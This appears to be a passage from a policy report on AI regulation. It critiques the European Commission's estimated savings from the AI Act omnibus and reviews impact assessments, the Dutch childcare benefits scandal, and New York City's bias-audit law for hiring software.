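Most of these inputs are assumptions. The 10%, for example, is the middle of a 5–15% range from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the draft AI Act. The count may be too low, because it omits providers outside the EU and firms with fewer than ten employees. But the Commission may have overstated the cost by treating it as annual, since a provider registers itself only once and has nothing new to enter in a year when it launches no exempted system. Even at ten times the estimate, the cost would be about €1.5 million, less than 1% of the claimed AI savings.

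### Staff training

Between half and three-quarters of the total claimed savings comes from ending the AI literacy duty. Parliament and the Council added this duty while negotiating the AI Act, so the 2021 assessment did not cover it. In September 2025 the European Commission asked members of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies promise to follow parts of the Act early, how much the duty added to their annual costs. Of the 44 respondents, 36% said up to €10,000, 17% said €10,000 to €50,000, 3% chose the next bracket, and 8% said more than €100,000.

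Nearly half of the firms surveyed had more than 750 employees. The Commission reasoned that an average firm would pay much less, and that many would train their staff without a legal duty. It settled on "up to" €1,000 per firm:

222,750 firms × €1,000 = €222.75 million a year

The Commission's figure of €1,000 per firm can't be derived from the survey answers. Taking the midpoint of each bracket, with €100,000 for the highest and zero for the firms that gave no figure, yields about €17,000 per firm, or €3.8 billion a year. That would be far too high for a population made up mostly of small firms, so the Commission was right to use a lower figure, but it had no data to show how much lower. If the true average is €300, the saving is €67 million.

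In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) point out that firms would still need staff who understand AI to meet their other obligations under the Act. This overlap weakens the case for a separate training duty, but it also means firms save less when the duty is removed.

The Commission expected the savings to reach €1.24 billion a year if 75% of firms used AI by 2030. Wider use would also expose more people to mistakes by untrained staff, but the Commission scaled up only the savings.

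### The delay

The 2021 assessment put the cost of the high-risk duties at €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. These maximum estimates assumed that firms could use harmonised standards, technical specifications that firms can follow to be presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards. The European Commission therefore asked the AI Pact firms how much more compliance would cost without them. In reply, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

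From these answers the Commission derived an average increase of 34%. It didn't show the calculation, but the midpoints of the brackets, with 80% for the highest, reproduce the result if the firms that gave no figure count as zero:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) = 34

The Commission wrongly counted firms that couldn't estimate an increase as expecting none. Excluding them raises the average from 34% to about 57% (34 ÷ 0.6), and the estimated saving from the delay from €68–204 million to €113–340 million a year. The error therefore made the Commission's proposal look less valuable.

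Neither average is very reliable. The percentages suggest that 15 or 30 firms answered this question, not all 44, so only 9 or 18 firms gave a number. Those firms had volunteered for the survey and were forecasting the cost of duties that had not started.

The Commission may also have underestimated the saving because firms can avoid the whole cost of complying during a delay, not just the extra 34%. By the Commission's figures, this would save them €268 million to €804 million a year until the duties begin, less whatever they have already spent or choose to spend anyway.

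### Adding up the savings

The Commission did not account for that end date in its total for the whole digital package. Its annex gives savings for businesses of "up to" €5.05 billion by 2029, which became "at least" €5 billion in the conclusion. The total is €1.04 billion in one-off savings plus three times the annual savings of €1.34 billion. Most of the annual figure comes from fewer cookie banners, but it also includes the full €204 million for the AI delay. The Commission thus counted the delay for three years, although it had proposed to postpone the duties by at most sixteen months. Roughly €400 million of the €5 billion is therefore counted for a period after the delay would have ended.

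There also seems to be a mistake in the estimate for small mid-caps. The Commission started with 38,000 such firms and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and 10% of the developers are subject to the high-risk rules. That gives about 519 firms, but the Commission wrote 1,250. Leaving out the 41% gives 1,267, so officials probably forgot that step. The correct saving would be about €1 million a year instead of €2.5 million.

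Parliament and the Council rejected the outright repeal of the training and registration duties. The changes they adopted account for about €74 million to €210 million of the claimed annual savings, nearly all of it from the delay. Once the last of the postponed duties begin in August 2028, only about €6 million a year will remain, plus whatever firms save because the training duty is now weaker. We can't estimate that last amount from the Commission's figures, because the Commission assumed that the duty would be repealed.

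### The missing side of the calculation

The European Commission described the benefits of the rules but did not quantify them. It expected no change to the AI Act's safety benefits, because the Act would cover the same systems and impose the same substantive requirements. It accepted that the delay could postpone the benefits for fundamental rights, but called this proportionate. It did not estimate how many people would be affected or how much they might lose.

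The conclusion about safety is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when patients, for example, have only existing medical-device law to protect them. The Commission's argument about feasibility is stronger, because the duties would have prevented less harm if many firms could not yet comply. But firms that did not comply would not have paid the higher compliance costs either, so the delay would also save less.

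The most detailed criticism of the figures is the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). The Berlin think tank argues that the Commission did a cost-savings analysis and called it a cost-benefit analysis. For example, the Commission counted what companies would save on AI training but not what governments would spend on the training and information they were supposed to offer instead. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 might also have to pay to adjust their plans. The centre quotes the Commission's own guidance, under which officials should assess indirect costs and benefits so that "cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits".

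Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė also conclude that the Commission did not consider wider costs. They recommend that Parliament demand better evidence for each major amendment, including evidence of who gains and who loses. Their study relies on published reactions and expert interviews, so it identifies gaps in the Commission's figures but does not provide the missing estimates.

The European Commission says it kept the aims of the rules and changed only how firms meet them. It promised easier compliance without weaker protection in its *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers for the public. This defence is convincing for a shorter documentation form that still shows whether a product is safe, but much less so for the proposals to abolish registration and the training duty, which would have removed obligations altogether. The Commission maintained that systems exempted by their own providers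 posed no significant risk, so registering them was an unjustified burden. But that risk assessment is the provider's own and may be wrong.

#### How much harm would registration have to prevent?

Governments can calculate how much harm a rule must prevent to justify its cost, even without an estimate of the harm. Registration would have to prevent €148,500 of harm a year to break even, or €100 for each of the 1,485 firms.

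If an unfair rejection by a hiring tool costs an applicant €10,000 in lost earnings, registration would break even by preventing fifteen such rejections a year across the EU. If wrongly exempted systems cause €100 million of harm a year, registration would break even by reducing that harm by 0.15%. Both examples use invented amounts and leave out what the authorities spend on handling the entries. Registration might still fail to break even if nobody reads the register. But the threshold is so low that the Commission needed much stronger evidence that registration was useless than a saving of €100 per firm.

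To break even at the Commission's assumed cost, the training duty would have to prevent €222.75 million of harm a year, 1,500 times the break-even figure for registration. The high-risk duties without standards would have to prevent harm equal to their full compliance cost of €268 million to €804 million a year, or about €0.60 to €1.80 per EU resident. Duties covering hiring, credit and medical devices could plausibly prevent that much harm, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

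### Are the costs too low?

Companies can reasonably object that such estimates miss the largest costs of regulation. A company may postpone a product because its lawyers can't work out which laws apply, and a count of hours spent on forms won't include the lost sales. Ashurst's *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, a law firm's summary of another study published by the European Parliament, reports that overlaps between the AI Act and related laws delay products and discourage the use of AI. The burden falls disproportionately on small European firms, which are less able to absorb the cost.

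In a survey of small and medium-sized firms from the Commission's consultations, 30% said their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and which rules applied to them, while 8% mentioned bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. Clear guidance may therefore save these firms more than shorter forms would, and it need not reduce protection. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that an amendment that makes the law less clear could cost firms more than it saves them.

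The 2021 figures may also be too low for the law that legislators passed. The Commission estimated a cost of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases, but this was for its own draft, before Parliament and the Council added further duties. The estimates also fit poorly with the Commission's later numbers. If 7,425 firms develop high-risk AI, as the registration estimate assumes, an annual total of €200 million to €600 million is about €27,000 to €81,000 per firm. Some firms have several systems, and the count leaves out foreign and very small providers, so the discrepancy doesn't show which figure is wrong.

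Actual spending would be better evidence than any of these forecasts. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that it had no reliable figures for compliance costs, because most of the Act had not yet begun to apply. The delay means regulators must wait until at least December 2027 to see what the high-risk duties cost in practice.

### Skipping the impact assessment

In November 2025 the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, also found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals without impact assessments. The finding covered proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, but not the AI or data proposals.

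The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* reports that Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. For the farm policy changes, the Commission published its supporting evidence only after legislators had approved the law. It did better with the digital package, publishing the staff working document alongside the proposals and receiving 512 responses to a call for evidence.

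The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases in June, after the Commission promised to record and explain its reasons whenever it skips an assessment in future. But the Ombudsman still doubted whether a call for evidence is enough consultation, since people have to respond before they can see the options that the Commission prefers. This concern is also relevant to the digital package, whose call for evidence closed five weeks before the proposals appeared. The Commission also plans a separate category for "targeted initiatives", which do not significantly change a law's objectives, but it has not yet made clear how thoroughly it will assess them.

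The Commission is conducting a Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. The public consultation ran until March 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, used it to call for removing conflicts between laws on data, privacy, online content, platforms and AI. The Commission plans to complete the review in the first quarter of 2027, too late to inform the AI Omnibus. The review could still inform the negotiations on the Data Omnibus if the Commission measures what the rules achieve as well as what they cost.

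## Impact assessments before deployment

A deployment impact assessment is an organisation's own study of how a system could harm people if the organisation uses it. Laws that mandate these assessments require the organisation to look for risks and address them, but usually let it decide which risks are acceptable.

If a city wants software to choose which welfare claims its inspectors should check, someone first has to notice that the project legally requires an assessment. The project team writes down what the software is for, what data it uses, who could be harmed if it is wrong, and how the city will prevent that harm. A privacy officer or another specialist comments on the draft, and a manager decides whether to go ahead, change the design or drop the project. A regulator or the public may see the result, depending on the law. But the organisation that wants the software usually also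 decides whether it is safe enough to use.

### Four versions of the duty

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. It names three such uses: handling sensitive data on a large scale, systematically monitoring public places on a large scale, and profiling people to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. For other uses, regulators have agreed on nine warning signs, such as scoring people, combining datasets or handling data about vulnerable groups. A use that shows two of these signs normally needs an assessment, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dutch public agencies that use software to decide whom to check.

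The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can forbid the project. If the organisation judges its safeguards sufficient, it can go ahead without showing the assessment to anyone, unless the regulator asks for it.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment will apply to a narrower group from December 2027. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists those covered as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV-screening tool is not covered, although the tool's provider has a separate duty to manage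 risks to fundamental rights. Deployers that are covered must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority, but do not have to wait for approval.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions, mostly multiple-choice, about the system and its safeguards. A formula converts the answers into a risk score, which places the system at one of four levels. Systems at level II and above need expert review, and a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

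If safeguards score at least 80% of the available points, the formula reduces the risk score by 15%. A system that scores 55%, which is level III, then drops to about 47%, which is level II, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The department's own staff answer the questions, so a few generous answers can remove this important protection.

In the United States, the Biden administration's memo M-24-10 had separate categories for federal AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, replaced it with memo M-25-21, which has a single "high-impact" category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition: AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions"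 with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use and write an assessment of its purpose, its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk.

The US memo has the strictest sanction on paper, because agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. But according to Mondaq, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations, and can exempt small pilots. Agencies must publicly disclose their waivers.

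| Assessment | Who must do it | Who sees it | What can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | Any organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data | The regulator, if high risk remains or if it asks | The organisation itself, or a ban by the regulator |
| AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | The market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary from most public bodies | The deployer itself, or the authority's general powers over dangerous systems |
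| Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | The public | Senior officials at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV |
| US assessment under M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The agency, and the budget office | The duty to stop using non-compliant AI |

### How many organisations do them

The most detailed count of risk assessments comes from the Dutch central government. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 287 in use or on trial, and said they had assessed the risks of 132 (46%). They had not assessed another 81 and did not know about the remaining 74. Even among the systems they considered high-risk, about a third had no assessment.

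The organisations did not necessarily break the law in the other cases, because most of the 287 systems were experiments, some used no personal data, and the AI Act's duty had not yet taken effect. However, the auditors did not verify the organisations' answers or read the 132 assessments, some of which were only quick scans.

Organisations can also avoid an assessment by deciding that their system is not risky. Three Dutch organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one classified it as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. They may have used it for different purposes, which would justify the different classes. But Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned in its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that organisations have an incentive to choose the lowest class because it frees them from the strictest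 requirements.

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI into line with M-25-21 or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, as well as NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration, had met the requirements. Others still had work to do or had reclassified some systems, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Homeland Security and Justice, which use AI in immigration and law enforcement, were also late publishing updated lists of their systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

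The American deadline did make agencies review their systems, and a reclassification can be correct. But the agencies were reporting on themselves, and without an outside check, nobody can tell how many systems were reclassified because they were harmless rather than because it was convenient.

### How good the assessments are

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden to find out what organisations consider when they assess AI. It held 26 with providers or deployers of AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, and 12 with experts. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

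Interviewees often overlooked the right most relevant to their own field. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. One provider said it had not written internal guidelines because its customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights. The sample is too small to represent European organisations in general, and the AI Act's duty to assess impacts had not yet started. But organisations that agree to discuss their AI with a rights agency are probably more careful than average.

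Several interviewees asked for templates and training, so part of the problem is that they don't know how to do an assessment. Dutch public agencies have a similar difficulty. Drouen and colleagues received 36 complete replies to a survey of 86 agencies and held group discussions with 11. Most of the agencies in the discussions carried out data protection impact assessments, and a growing number also used a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. They struggled to work out how the two fitted together and how much detail was enough. Most did not yet explicitly include testing for discrimination in their regular reviews.

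Outside auditors have found problems that an organisation's own staff missed or tolerated. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which created a risk of discrimination. It also had not assessed the consequences for data protection. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

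### Whether they change or stop projects

There is little evidence that assessments change what organisations do. In the clearest positive example, one agency told Drouen and colleagues that it examines the data before building a risk profile and abandons the profile if the data are poor. It also stops if it finds, for instance, a difference between men and women that it cannot explain. The researchers did not check how often this happens.

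FRA heard of an employer that measured its AI system's bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new measures. In 2020, researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry that a tool for predicting reoffending used postcodes, which could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that officials took the warning "very seriously" but thought the scientific evidence justified using neighbourhood and income. The tool stayed in use. The warning contained the kind of information that an impact assessment is supposed to produce, although it was not a formal assessment.

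A review may have more influence when the organisation must justify keeping a system. The Dutch police had used a tool since 2014 to predict who would become violent. When its validity was due for re-examination, they withdrew it because they doubted it was useful, according to NL Times (2023).

Regulators can also push organisations to do better assessments. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to teenagers, of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had carried out a more thorough assessment, and the chatbot remained available throughout.

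Canada's published assessments have two limitations as evidence of whether assessments change or stop projects. First, a form shows the final answers, not what the project looked like beforehand. For example, the immigration department gave a level II rating to a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. The tool can find simple applications eligible but cannot refuse anyone. The department may have added that limit because of the assessment or planned it from the start. Second, departments publish assessments for systems they intend to use, so a project abandoned after a bad score may leave no public trace.

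This second problem applies to every country. An assessment that prevents a harmful project usually leaves nothing to study, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the GDPR has required assessments for more than eight years, and one would expect more organisations to have described a project they stopped, if only to show that they take the duty seriously.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

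The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Europe's best-known failure of a government algorithm, is a useful test of what an impact assessment could have achieved. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and algorithms had a central role in selecting them, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Many parents had to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors in their paperwork. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

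From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model that scored benefit applications and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reports that the model used dual nationality as a criterion for fraud risk. The Dutch data protection regulator, in an investigation published in 2020, instead described the criterion as whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the authority €2.75 million.

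#### Which duties applied

No statute clearly required an impact assessment when the model started. A Dutch government policy from September 2013 called for privacy assessments of new IT systems, but the GDPR's legal duty did not apply until May 2018. Even then, regulators' guidance focused on new processing and on existing processing whose risks had changed. The authority could have argued that an old model did not qualify, though this argument would have been weak for a model that kept learning from new data. Most of the damage had been done by the time assessments became explicitly mandatory for automated risk selection. *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, from the Dutch interior ministry, notes that a Dutch list has required them since November 2019.

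No pre-launch assessment of the model appears to have been published. The authority's handling of a related system, a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, suggests that it did not treat the duty to assess risks as urgent. In 2022 the regulator fined it €3.7 million over the blacklist, including €450,000 for failing to involve its own data protection officer in time when it assessed the blacklist's risks.

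#### Whether an assessment would have helped

A proper assessment before launch would very probably have exposed the use of nationality. It would have required a list of the data the model used and an explanation of why each item was necessary. A privacy officer could have found nationality on that list without a statistical test, and would have had good reason to question it.

It is much less certain that the authority would have removed the nationality criterion. Officials regarded nationality as relevant because foreign nationals must meet residence conditions to receive the benefit. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, gave a stronger warning. She wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of fraud cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

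Removing nationality would also have solved only part of the problem. The model could still have picked out many of the same families through related characteristics, such as income, and only numerical bias testing would have revealed this. Staff selected some groups of parents without the model. The demand to repay everything came from how the authority and the courts interpreted benefits law, which an assessment of the software would probably not have covered.

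An assessment could therefore have prevented some of the discrimination, if someone with the power to stop the model had read it and acted. It would have done little about the harsh repayments, which caused much of the suffering. The AI Act's assessment addresses the problem more directly, because the deployer must describe the harm people could suffer and how it will respond if they do. But a public authority that already uses such a system when the duties begin in December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply.

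### The case for dropping the duty

Colorado would have required businesses to assess high-risk AI every year, but it repealed the requirement before it took effect. One argument against such a requirement is that companies grade themselves, so a careless company can copy a template, and a careful one would look for problems anyway. Discrimination is also already illegal, with or without a report. And a small business that buys its software may be unable to see how the software works, so its assessment would mostly repeat the seller's claims.

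Some of the European evidence supports this argument. One Dutch organisation told the auditors that the time its developers spent on accountability tasks could be "paralysing". The agencies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed wanted more integrated assessments because the existing ones partly overlapped. Under Colorado's law, a business that followed the required procedures would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so a well-written assessment could have protected a company whose system still discriminated. Lauren Edelman found that American courts similarly rewarded employers' equal-opportunity procedures.

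The main reply is that assessments are useful as evidence even when they do not prevent harm directly. A rejected borrower or a regulator often cannot prove what a lender knew about its model. If the lender wrote in its assessment that the model might disadvantage older applicants and used it anyway, it can hardly claim later that the problem was unforeseeable. A missing assessment is also easy to prove. In 2019 the Swedish data protection regulator fined a local authority that had used facial recognition to take attendance at a school, partly because its impact assessment was inadequate. The regulator did not have to show that any pupil had suffered a loss.

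Companies know that a regulator or court may read an impact assessment, so their lawyers may remove anything incriminating. This makes the assessment less informative, but it still records what data the system used, what the company said the system was for and who approved it. Investigators can compare those statements with what happened.

The evidence supports changing the duty more than dropping it. Many organisations skip assessments or do them badly, and few seem to act on the results. Better forms would help those that do not know what to write, but would not have made the Dutch tax authority listen to its own lawyer. For the systems that can do the most damage, someone outside the project needs to read the assessment and have the power to stop the project. FRA likewise concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight with enough money and expertise. For low-risk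 software, the same process would add cost and prevent very little harm.

Governments can also combine assessments without weakening them. The Dutch interior ministry plans to link its online forms for the data protection and human rights assessments, and to add the EU's AI Act template, so that officials do not have to do the same work twice. It expected the template in mid-2026.

### One European list

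The Data Omnibus (officially the Digital Omnibus) would keep the GDPR's assessment duty but change how organisations find out whether it applies. At present, each national regulator must publish a list of uses of personal data that always need an assessment, and may publish another of uses that never do. A company operating in ten EU countries may have to check ten sets of lists. The European Commission has proposed replacing them with one pair of lists for the whole EU. The European Data Protection Board would draft the lists, along with a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them.

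This could save companies work without reducing protection, and many organisations have said they need a common template. The effect depends on what the lists contain. If the mandatory list left out automated risk selection, which the Dutch list includes, an agency would have to decide for itself whether its system was high-risk. The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) admits in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) that agencies are still unsure what counts as risk selection, so some would probably get this wrong. A loosely worded exemption for routine checks on benefit claims would be worse, because an agency could then introduce a model like the Dutch one without a data protection impact assessment.

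## Bias audits and performance tests

A bias audit produces numbers, usually by comparing how often a system favours people from different groups, while an impact assessment can describe a risk without measuring it. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The city was the first place in the world to require them for commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so its law has the longest record of any such law.

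The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the auditor measures

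Some tools choose who goes through to the next stage. For these, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages the group. This is only a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination above 0.8 or none below it.

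Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 170 of 400 from group B. The ratio for group B is 0.85, which passes. But another 200 people applied without stating their group, so the auditor leaves them out. If 100 of them came from each group, and the tool selected 60 from group A and 20 from group B, the ratio for all applicants is 0.73, which fails.

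| Applicants | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group recorded | 200 of 400 (50%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Group not recorded | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.73 |

The auditor sees only the first row. The law requires the audit to state how many people it left out, but nobody can tell from that number whether including them would have raised or lowered the ratio.

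A low ratio can also arise by chance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants and only 20 of them belong to a particular group, it has a 13% chance of selecting seven or fewer of the 20, which gives a ratio of 0.7 or less. With 400 applicants in the group, a ratio that low would almost never occur. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but the results often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

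Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison may be of little use to an employer that interviews only the top tenth. If groups A and B each have 400 applicants, and 210 from A and 190 from B score above the median, the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.90. But the top 80 applicants could be 55 from A and 25 from B, a ratio of 0.45.

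The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool finds suitable people. Given enough applicants, software that picked among them at random would pass easily.

Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish its audit results, but not to fix the tool or stop using it, even if the audit finds a ratio of 0.5. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer software and let applicants avoid less fair tools. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a published audit could help someone bring a case under them.

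### Few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

A missing report does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such software, may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. The law requires an audit only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives that output, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The term "null compliance" in the study's title refers to this problem.

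Later searches found more audits, but still not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe searching for hundreds of hours and finding audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but it would be surprising if only 2% of the companies used a tool that the law covers.

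Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than not publishing one. At the maximum rate, the fine for one violation lasting a whole year is $547,500. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give the claimant evidence. When *Null Compliance* appeared, no federal agency had offered any protection to employers that published their results, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a client against doing an audit.

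### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues analysed the 116 audits, from 44 reports, that they had found by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code.

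This can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, in which nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, then 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of the low ratios probably reflect small groups and chance, and others may reflect real discrimination, but the summaries rarely give enough detail to tell which.

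In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to a single group. In the example above, group B would have 600 applicants, of whom the tool selected between 170 and 370. Group A's selection rate was 50%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.23.

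On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that could be checked might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Both figures also assume that the tool rejected every missing applicant from the group in question, so they are worst cases that the audits cannot rule out, not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

Applicants may learn little about an employer from the audit it posts, even if the audit's data are complete. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling makes sense for a small employer with too few applicants for reliable numbers. But employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that treats groups alike at one cut-off may not at another.

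When auditors have too little real data, they may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are roughly equal for every group, so auditors can learn nothing about the tool from them.

Some auditors also seem to have misunderstood the calculation. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor compares each group with the most successful one, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Another auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers hire the auditor and decide what to post, so the auditor may have been lenient,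 or its clients may not have published the bad results.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had taken an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

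In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits and so has an interest in stronger enforcement, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers obey the law.

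The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department did not use its workbook for such investigations or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

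The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so they had all at least tried to comply. The review therefore could not detect employers that had ignored the law.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints to the right place, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it said there was no evidence of widespread violations, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding other violations, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. The biggest gap therefore remains, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't complain.

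#### Changes in 2026

The department now has more money and a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May he told the council that the department could employ 561 people, more than ever before, but had filled only 409 of the posts (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

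Hiring tools may soon get more attention. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's client warning *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to list their hiring tools.

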